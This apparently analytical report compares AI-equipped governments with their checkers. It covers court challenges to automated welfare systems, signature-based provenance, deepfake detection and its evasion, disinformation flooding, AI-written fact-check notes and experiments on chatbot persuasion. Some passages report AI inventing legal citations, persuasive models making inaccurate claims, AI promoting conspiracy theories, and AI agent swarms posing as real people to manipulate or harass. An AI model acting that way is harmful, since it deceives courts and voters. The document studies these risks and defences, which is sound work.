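A court that strikes down the rule behind a decision can protect everyone the rule affects. If the ministry applied one unlawful formula to ten million names, the court can reject the formula for all of them without the campaigner having to check any other names.

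*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains how American courts came to review experts whose work they didn't fully understand. Since 1887, Congress and the courts have required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, so a judge can check whether a decision was plausible without repeating the agency's analysis. This saves judges work, but Caputo thinks the accumulated procedures have made government slower and harder to understand. The latest revision of the American limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments.

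Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. Caputo wants each system to have a dossier documenting its purpose, tests and versions. Under his proposal, an agency would have to go through a new legal process whenever an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He also suggests that judges use AI to examine large records, so they wouldn't have to choose between trusting the experts and learning their field. Both ideas depend on agencies telling the truth in the dossier, as the audit in Amsterdam depended on the city's totals.

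### SyRI, the childcare scandal and Robodebt

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. Its legal basis took effect in January 2014, and officials used it mainly in poor neighborhoods. A coalition of civil society groups sued in March 2018. The government refused to reveal the risk model, partly because people might change their behavior to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges couldn't verify how the system worked and counted that against the state, so the plaintiffs won without having to test the software. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

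The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal lasted longer and did far more harm, partly because of the courts. The tax authority pursued parents for fraud over missing signatures or small unpaid contributions, and made many repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a risk model that included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Families challenged the demands from about 2014, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. By then many parents had lost homes or jobs, and authorities had taken more than a thousand children of affected families into care, though nobody knows how many of those cases the debts caused. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

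In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. The memo might have helped these families years earlier, but it became public only in 2020, after reporters and two members of parliament had spent years asking for information. A model could have read it in a second, but nobody outside the government had it until then.

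Australia's Robodebt scheme hardly needed AI. From 2015 the government compared benefit claims with annual tax records, and assumed that people had earned their income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. The system divided her A$26,000 by 26 and calculated that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had reported no income. The government then demanded money back, and she had to find old payslips to prove that she didn't owe it. The scheme cut the state's costs by making claimants do the checking.

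Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began ruling against this method in March 2017. The government didn't appeal, and so avoided the risk of a binding judgment. The first level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so other people couldn't rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton sued in federal court in 2019, the government wiped out her debt, leaving the court little to decide. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It also stopped relying on income averaging alone. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

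| System | How long it ran | First challenges to outcome | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Six years (2014 to 2020) | Almost two years | Officials profiled residents of several neighborhoods in secret |
| Childcare benefits | More than a decade | About five years | Tax authority demanded ruinous repayments from about 26,000 parents, on early estimates |
| Robodebt | Just over four years (2015 to 2019) | Two years and eight months | Government made unlawful claims on about 433,000 people |

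If Robodebt created debts at a steady rate, about 8,000 people received one every month. Roughly 270,000 of the victims would then have received theirs in the 32 months between the first tribunal ruling and Amato's case. More compute for the claimants would hardly have shortened that period, but a rule suspending automated debts while a test case was pending might have. Compensation took longer still, since the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million only in September 2025.

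All three governments eventually complied, but their countries had independent courts and a free press. An aggressor who expects to control the courts within a year doesn't need to win a lawsuit that takes two years to decide.

### New cases, and filings written by AI

In October 2025 the United Auto Workers and two other American unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. They allege that the government uses AI to scan the social media posts of visa holders and permanent residents, and punishes people for views it dislikes. The unions don't have the software, but part of their case is that members have deleted posts or stopped speaking out for fear of losing their visas. People can testify to that without knowing how the scanning works.

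Secrecy can still defeat such a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by Amnesty International and others to foreign surveillance because they couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their own calls. An aggressor who never tells people that a system has flagged them may leave nobody with the right to sue.

People can also complain to regulators. After the reports about Unit 8200, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to act against Microsoft, whose European headquarters are in Ireland. The complaint's central allegation, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*, is that the company's processing facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Israel's justice ministry had warned in a 2022 opinion, which leaked along with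 the other documents, that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, but the project went ahead.

AI makes it cheaper to bring cases like these, but it gives judges more to check. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on the conduct of lawyers for a homeless man who had sued a London council for housing. His barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or invented the citations deliberately. Courts have made similar mistakes. Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 and later told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft them.

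Filings that nobody needed to write by hand could also lengthen the wait for everyone. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take random amounts of time, the average case takes

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases a judge can decide in a year and λ is the number that arrive. If a judge can decide ten complex cases a year and receives eight, the average case takes six months. If AI raises that to nine and a half, it takes two years. A 19% increase in filings has quadrupled the delay, which suits a ministry that only needs to hold on until the election. The ministry can add to the pile itself, with motions and appeals that cost it almost nothing to write.

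Some defenses against fake or mass AI-written filings take very little compute. A court can require lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite, so that a clerk can confirm it exists, and can fine those who file fakes. It can also hear one test case first and suspend the rest. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, one binding ruling in 2017 could have spared the tribunal hundreds of thousands of potential appeals. AI could now write those appeals for every claimant in an afternoon.

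## Provenance checks and the flooding of fact-checkers

A leaked order or a phone video of police at a polling station usually has no official copy to compare it with, unlike a case cited in court, which a clerk can look up. The ministry can call the order or video a fake, and people may well believe it, because AI can now produce convincing fakes. If the file carries a digital signature, though, a campaigner can show in a fraction of a second where it came from.

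### How a signature works

A signer has two long, mathematically linked numbers called keys. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, her computer reduces it to a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can run a check that passes only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. After hashing the file, a laptop can finish the check in less than a thousandth of a second.

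A forger without the private key has to work it out from the public one. For the most common modern signatures, the best known method takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At the 10²³ operations per second that Forethought thinks one company could have by 2030, that takes

3.4 × 10³⁸ / 10²³ = 3.4 × 10¹⁵ seconds

or about 100 million years. With a thousand times more compute it would still take 100,000 years. A large enough quantum computer could break these signatures, but cryptographers have already standardized replacements that should resist one.

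The campaigner may find that the ministry's own mail server signed the leaked emails. Many mail servers sign outgoing email automatically, so a reporter with the complete original message can often show that it came from the ministry's server and that nobody has changed it. The ministry could spoil this evidence by regularly publishing its old private signing keys, because anyone could then have made the signature.

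### From the camera to the viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard that uses signatures to record a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed. For example, a reporter could photograph a notice at a polling station with a camera that supports the standard.

1. **Capture.** The camera writes down facts about the picture, such as when and on what device she took it. The standard calls these assertions. One of them contains a hash of the image.
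2. **Signed record.** The camera lists the hashes of all the assertions in a "claim" and signs it. As imgkey, a website that explains the standard, points out, changing any assertion changes its hash, and the signed claim then no longer matches. The claim, assertions and signature form a manifest, which travels inside the file.
3. **Edits.** When an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that records the crop, lists the original as an ingredient, and carries the program's own signature.
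4. **Check.** The viewer's software works through the order set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials*. It finds the latest manifest and claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's credentials. After that it checks the assertions, repeats the process for the ingredients, and compares the image with its hash.

A picture with ten recorded edits needs eleven signature checks, which still take only milliseconds.

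A valid record shows that a particular key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since, but the picture can still be misleading. Officials could have staged the scene, or somebody could have pointed a signing camera at a screen playing an AI-made video.

The record also doesn't automatically name a person, because the camera or program signs the claim. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes an optional addition in which a named person separately signs some of the assertions. A dissident would probably leave it out. Even with a name attached, the check can't show whether the owner or a thief used the key.

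C2PA also relies on a list of trusted signers, which the coalition manages. According to imgkey, coalition members have discussed what to do if a government insists on issuing credentials only to journalists it has licensed, but they haven't yet had to decide such a case. An aggressor who can't forge a signature might therefore pressure the coalition or a camera maker, which takes lawyers and threats rather than compute.

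The record is easy to lose. Social platforms usually re-encode the pictures people upload, and many discard the manifest. Even if a platform keeps it, the re-encoded image no longer matches the hash. Taking a screenshot also loses the record. Most genuine files have no record either, so a missing one isn't a sign of forgery. Newer versions of the standard allow soft bindings, which is imgkey's term for fingerprints or invisible watermarks that survive moderate changes and that software can use to find the original record. A newspaper can also keep the original file and let anyone examine it.

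### Watermarks and detectors

Signatures help most with proving that a file is real. A checker can look for a watermark or use a detector to show that a file is fake.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output, as Google's SynthID does. Checking for one takes little compute if the company provides a detector. But a forger who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a recording is genuine. A ministry could also pass a genuine recording through an AI editor that adds a watermark, then circulate the marked copy as proof that the recording is fake.

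A detector judges a file by its content, so it doesn't need the generator's cooperation. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file, so 50% is no better than guessing. *DF26* (2026) tested two strong video detectors on recent AI video without retraining them. One fell from 94.3% on an older benchmark to 49.8%, and the other from 92.3% to 63.1%. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a detector that scored about 99% on laboratory collections and about 80% on fakes gathered from the internet.

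Commercial detection products vary widely in accuracy. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several in September 2025. The best, Incode, was right 91% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine files, while another was right only 49.6% of the time. If a newsroom received 1,000 genuine videos and ten fakes, Incode would wrongly flag about 26 of the genuine ones at that rate. Even if it also caught all ten fakes, nearly three quarters of the videos it flagged would be real.

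Detecting fakes is a contest, like a lawsuit, because an aggressor can rework his fakes until they pass a public detector. The ministry could reword its removal letters to get past a published test in the same way. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which small deliberate changes to a file defeated detectors that otherwise performed well. A checker has to keep retraining her detector as new generators appear, and the aggressor may be using one that nobody outside his organization has seen. Signatures don't have this weakness, because a better video generator doesn't help a forger get the private key.

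### The liar's dividend

Doubt about real recordings can help an aggressor even if he never makes a fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by falsely dismissing real evidence as fabricated. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Tesla's lawyers tried this in court when they argued that Elon Musk's recorded remarks about self-driving cars might be deepfakes.

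*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician's scandal, and some then saw the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what's true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Among participants who read about the scandal, these denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The denials gained support even among people who favored the other party.

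They mostly failed against video, producing a gain in only one of four comparisons. But the surveys date from 2021 and 2022, before AI video became common. In another experiment in the series, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

A newer experiment suggests that video may be losing its protection against false claims that it is fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, real clips of two American state legislators slurring their words, and presented the clips as possible evidence of drunkenness. Half the participants then read an apology from the politician, and half read a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim and 3.0 each after the apology.

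The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so part of the difference may come from the apology, which admits fault. Only about a sixth of the effect came from people thinking the video was manipulated. Grohmann and colleagues argue that the earlier studies understated the problem because many participants already knew the clips.

These results are bad for the campaigner, because her best evidence is a written order, and false denials worked best against that kind of evidence. A signed email would therefore help her more than any detector, at least with people who trust whoever checked the signature.

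Doubt can also affect a coup directly. Schiff and colleagues recount how an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. A signature could have shown that the video came from the president's office, but not that he was well.

### Operation Overload

Since at least 2024, a pro-Russian campaign has been sending newsrooms fabricated material and asking them to check it. The Finnish research group CheckFirst described it in *Operation Overload*, a June 2024 report written with Reset Tech and more than 20 fact-checking organizations. More than 800 organizations had received emails or social media messages urging them to verify dubious claims, mostly about Ukraine, France and Germany. The senders had made the fakes themselves, to use up journalists' time and perhaps get the claims repeated in published debunkings.

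In a later report, CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 fabricated items since September 2024. The material was often AI-generated or deceptively edited and used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The campaign faked the voices of journalists and public figures and spread the results on Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok.

Six hundred items in less than a year is about two a day, so the flooding depended on sending the same items to many checkers. If checking an item took two hours and 800 organizations each checked all 600, they would spend 960,000 hours, or more than 500 years of one person's working time. If one organization checked each item and told the others, the work would take 1,200 hours, about eight months for one person. The partners in the first report did something like this by sharing what they had received.

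The defense seems to have worked in at least one region. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the campaign continues but affects fact-checkers in Southeast Europe much less, because they know about it and have better digital security. CheckFirst advises journalists not to report on single fakes without explaining the campaign behind them, since debunking a fake in isolation may only spread the claim.

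The network has since moved on to other elections, including German state elections from June 2026 (Meyer, 2026, *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*). Before the American midterms, it imitated the magazine Mother Jones in a video claiming that the Democratic Party had paid the head of CNN $259 million to promote "gender transition among children". Mother Jones (2026) reports that X counted 155,000 views within a day, though that number is probably inflated.

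UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a Bloomberg analysis of 130 items that the network published between September 10 and October 9. Some posts gained as many as 200,000 views in the first hour and then stopped gaining any. One video had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

If checkers decide what to check by how far a claim has spread, the aggressor can waste their time by buying views. Checkers would do better to look at whether established accounts are repeating the claim.

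Platforms can limit the flood by removing accounts. WIRED's 2025 article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reported that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts, while X had done very little. By October 2026, X had suspended 80% of the accounts in Bloomberg's analysis, but new ones kept appearing.

AI could defeat the sharing strategy by making a different fake for every newsroom. Editors could then ignore requests from strangers, which would do little harm if nobody else had seen the fakes. But it would seriously harm the campaigner, because her genuine order might come from an address the editors don't know.

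### AI-written notes on X

X lets users attach corrections to posts through Community Notes. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and an algorithm shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outsiders have also been able to connect AI systems that write notes, but human raters still decide which notes appear.

The number of notes shown per day has risen 86% since then, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). They work on the program for the company that owns X, so their figures are not independent. The company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, but its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts showing a note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

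The system saves raters' time through triage. X sorts posts by how many users have asked for a note or questioned the post's truth, and it gives more weight to people whose earlier requests proved useful. That makes demand harder to fake than views. The company's AI writer then predicts which posts are likely to end up displaying a note. It skips many posts that few people have seen, because a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear. It also deletes notes that are doing badly. AI writers may submit more notes as their net success rate rises, with 50 a day allowed at 10% and 500 at 20%, which stops anyone from flooding the raters with bad notes.

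In an independent test, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) used their own AI system to write 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. Raters on the left and right also preferred them, though the advantage was smaller on the right. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, against 18% of the human notes), partly because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

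The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker's results suggest that AI does best where authoritative sources exist, as in medicine. A note writer can look up a vaccine trial but may find no authoritative source on a video that appeared an hour ago.

The requirement that opponents agree keeps partisan notes off the platform, but it could also block true ones. If the ministry's supporters rate every note about the electoral register as unhelpful, the campaigner's correction may never appear, however well she documents it. The company owns both the platform and the most productive note writer. It has published the code and rating data, so outsiders can check whether the algorithm follows the stated rules. They can also run competing AI note writers, but only 19 of the accounts that earned the right to publish AI notes were still active, and some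 of those belong to the company.

### What European law requires since December

European law tries to make fakes easier to recognize at the source. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026). Companies had until December 2 to comply for generators already on the market. Those who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also disclose the use of AI.

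The law leaves the method open. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency* describes an early draft of the accompanying voluntary code, which recommended combining visible labels with metadata or watermarks because people can remove any single mark.

Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that about 190 companies and organizations had signed the code by the end of July. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Content made before August 2 needs no label, and people who use AI for purely private purposes are exempt.

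These rules should help against careless forgers who use commercial generators. Operation Overload's operators won't label their fakes, but the companies whose tools they use now have to mark the output. That gives fact-checkers an easy test until the operators switch to models that don't mark their output. But if most AI images carry labels, viewers may trust an unlabeled fake more than they do now.

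A government could also avoid labeling much of its own propaganda, because AI-written text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it before publication. Hamit notes that the Commission doesn't count a spelling and grammar check as review, but a ministry could have an official read and approve each article. The main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which may answer to the same government.

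## Countering persuasion aimed at a whole population

Signatures and labels help people see where a message came from, but a ministry may have no reason to hide that it is the source. It could openly have AI systems talk to every voter and argue that it removed only dead or ineligible people from the register. The campaigner would then have to win back voters without having seen the arguments they heard.

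Three quantities determine how much such a campaign achieves. The effect per exposure is how far one message or conversation moves the average person who receives it. Reach is the number of people it gets to, and how often. Compute per exposure is the processing power that one message or conversation takes. Suppose getting one person into a conversation costs a, the compute for it costs c, and it persuades a share e of the people who take part. Each persuaded person then costs

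(a + c)/e

An aggressor with a large compute budget can sustain a high c, and a better model may raise e, but neither reduces a, the cost of getting somebody to listen.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that measured the effect per exposure, using 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

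Models trained with ten times as much compute were about 1.6 points more persuasive. This is the same logarithmic pattern as in the test-time curves, so a thousandfold advantage in training compute adds about 4.8 points. If the checker's model moves people by 10 points, the aggressor's moves them by about 15. The aggressor's advantage may be even smaller, because among the commercial models, which companies had each refined in their own way, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

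Training a model to persuade can make up for its small size. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that probably took 50 times as much compute to train. They conclude that people with limited compute could build highly persuasive systems. However, the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with real people. A newsroom could download Llama in an hour, but it would have to collect similar conversations or get someone to share theirs.

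The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of facts. Models told to do this were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, but they were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it argued with facts, compared with 78% otherwise. Deliberate lying didn't help, though. A model told to use invented information made more false claims and was no more persuasive. So an honest checker isn't at a disadvantage within a conversation, as long as she has enough true things to say.

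Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A government that reads everyone's messages would therefore gain little by using them to personalize its arguments, though it might still learn whom to approach. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

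### Conversations about candidates

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, a realistic estimate for political advertising is a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choice.

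People who opposed the AI's candidate moved most. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the shift among opposition supporters reached 10 points in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, so there was more room to persuade them. Few people have a settled opinion about how a ministry maintains its electoral register, so the ministry and the campaigner should both find it easier to persuade them on that subject.

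Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them doesn't seem to protect them, since the study participants already knew this (Nature Asia, 2025). However, Vargiu and Nai caution that real voters hear many competing messages and can stop listening to any of them.

### Chatbots against debating champions

A checker without AI could send volunteers to talk to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations. Most of the humans were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were each paid to research them for about eight hours.

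| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies reliably beat the AI. Its advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A checker who relies on volunteers would therefore persuade people by several points less per conversation than a ministry with AI, but she could recover most of that by renting an ordinary commercial model. She needs a model of similar quality,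 but far less compute than the ministry.

The participants could barely notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

AI also changed how much people gave to charity. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

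Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, as had the AI's effect on donations. An aggressor who wants to keep people persuaded must reach them repeatedly or shortly before the vote.

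### The price of getting people to listen

In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examines the cost of persuading people who must first be recruited. It begins with two survey experiments involving 10,417 Americans, in which chatbots changed opinions about as much as campaign videos did. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

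The chatbots might have been more persuasive with different instructions. Chen and colleagues told them to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers do. In the British experiments, chatbots given a prompt based on that kind of canvassing were less persuasive than chatbots simply told to persuade.

The researchers then ran ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 payment, and also recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website. The table compares these methods with unskippable YouTube video ads.

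| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ads, no payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Facebook and Instagram ads, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

Compute accounted for only about five cents of the $3.68, or a little over 1%. Even if compute had been free, a persuaded voter would still have cost $73. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At their prices, this campaign would cost about $4 million, including less than $60,000 for compute.

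The comparison with video depends on a guess. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey, but that a video ad works 1% as well, which was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they asked. With the median estimate of 14%, a persuaded voter costs about $7 by video, and chatbots look like a poor investment.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company whose assistant people already use doesn't need to advertise for listeners, so a is close to zero. At five cents of compute per conversation and a 5% success rate, it pays about $1 per persuaded person. A checker who uses the same model but has to recruit through ads pays up to $74 to win each person back.

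### A correction helps only the people it reaches

The strongest argument for parity concerns reach. Suppose the ministry's AI has moved voters 10 points toward believing that the removals were fair. The campaigner publishes a correction that reaches 10% of them and undoes half the effect on each person it reaches. The average shift is now

10 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 9.5 points

Her correction works quite well on the people who see it but has almost no effect on the country as a whole. The table shows how many points of the shift remain after other corrections.

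| Share of persuaded people reached | Correction undoes a quarter | Undoes half | Undoes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.75 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 8.75 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 7.75 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

More compute might help her write a better correction, which moves her to the right in the table. But in the top row, even a perfect correction removes only 1 of the 10 points. To remove more, she has to move down the table, which takes readers, airtime or access to a platform.

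Her corrections may reach fewer people who need them than the size of her readership suggests, because many of her readers probably doubted the ministry already.

She may have some time, since most of the ministry's effect would disappear within a year, but that won't help if the ministry holds its conversations in the week before the election.

### Messages that cancel out

Several findings suggest that a checker can manage with less reach than the persuader. One is that opposing arguments can neutralize each other. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people encountered it. If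 that holds outside the laboratory, the ministry gains little by repeating a weak argument to someone who has heard one strong reply.

In a 2010 paper, Chong and Druckman found that competing messages cancel out when people receive them at the same time. When the messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one has faded. An aggressor would therefore want to send its message last, too late for anyone to answer.

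Opposing messages cancel out only for people who receive both. Some governments pay to deliver both sides. California, for example, sends voters a guide with arguments for and against each statewide ballot measure. The state, rather than the campaigner, then pays to reach each person. But the state also prints the guide, and a ministry that is manipulating the register can't be expected to mail out the campaigner's objections.

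### Correcting people one conversation at a time

Conversations with AI can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

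This effect faded much less than the effects on political attitudes, perhaps because the AI could answer the specific evidence each person gave. The campaigner is also making a factual claim, so she might hope for similar results. However, the technique can also promote falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which AI convinced people to believe conspiracy theories.

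Correcting people this way costs as much per person as persuading them did. If the ministry has persuaded ten million people and the campaigner recruits them at $3.68 each, she needs about $37 million, only $500,000 of it for compute. Even with the money, she probably couldn't recruit them all, since fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid ad had a real conversation.

General-purpose chatbots already do part of this work. The Brennan Center tested popular ones between February and August 2026, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognize AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even files they had made themselves. A voter who asks her assistant about the voter register may get a good correction without the campaigner doing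 or paying anything. The company that runs the assistant pays instead, and it can also change the answer.

### Warnings in advance

Psychologists use the term "inoculation" for warning people about a manipulative technique in advance to make them more resistant to it. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos that explain techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas. They ran some of the videos as YouTube ads for about five cents per view. Viewers were about 5% better at recognizing the technique in a test question soon afterwards.

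A checker makes such a video once, with hardly any compute, and can show it to everyone. But at five cents a view, reaching 100 million people costs $5 million, and the company that sells the ad space can refuse to run it. Recognizing a technique is also a much weaker result than rejecting a false claim. The AI systems in the British experiments persuaded people mainly with many plausible facts, and a video about scapegoating wouldn't help with those.

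Specific warnings are probably more useful when a checker can guess which lies to expect. An electoral commission could state in every polling notice that it never changes the date of an election by text message. This would cost almost nothing extra, because the notices go to every voter anyway. Such a warning only works against lies that somebody has anticipated.

### One broadcast for everybody

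A broadcast takes the same work to make for a thousand viewers as for ten million. In February 1981, armed officers took the Spanish parliament hostage, and rebel troops occupied the state broadcaster that evening but then left. After one in the morning, King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform and said that he had ordered the army to uphold the constitution. The coup collapsed within a day. The king didn't need more resources than the plotters, but he did need a station that would put him on the air and soldiers who believed him.

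Few checkers have a king's authority, but a public broadcaster with a large and politically mixed audience could do something similar for the campaigner. It would reach some of the people who believed the ministry, whereas her own newspaper might not. This still has a cost, because taxpayers or license holders have paid for decades to build that audience. An aggressor in government can also appoint the broadcaster's director or cut its budget, and usually has time to do so before an election.

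### Thousands of people who don't exist

An aggressor can try to manufacture trust as well as arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary people. The agents keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little supervision. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a crowd of fake neighbors could persuade someone who would ignore an official advertisement. The agents could also harass a journalist until she stops writing.

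Earlier influence campaigns had trouble reaching many people. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back.

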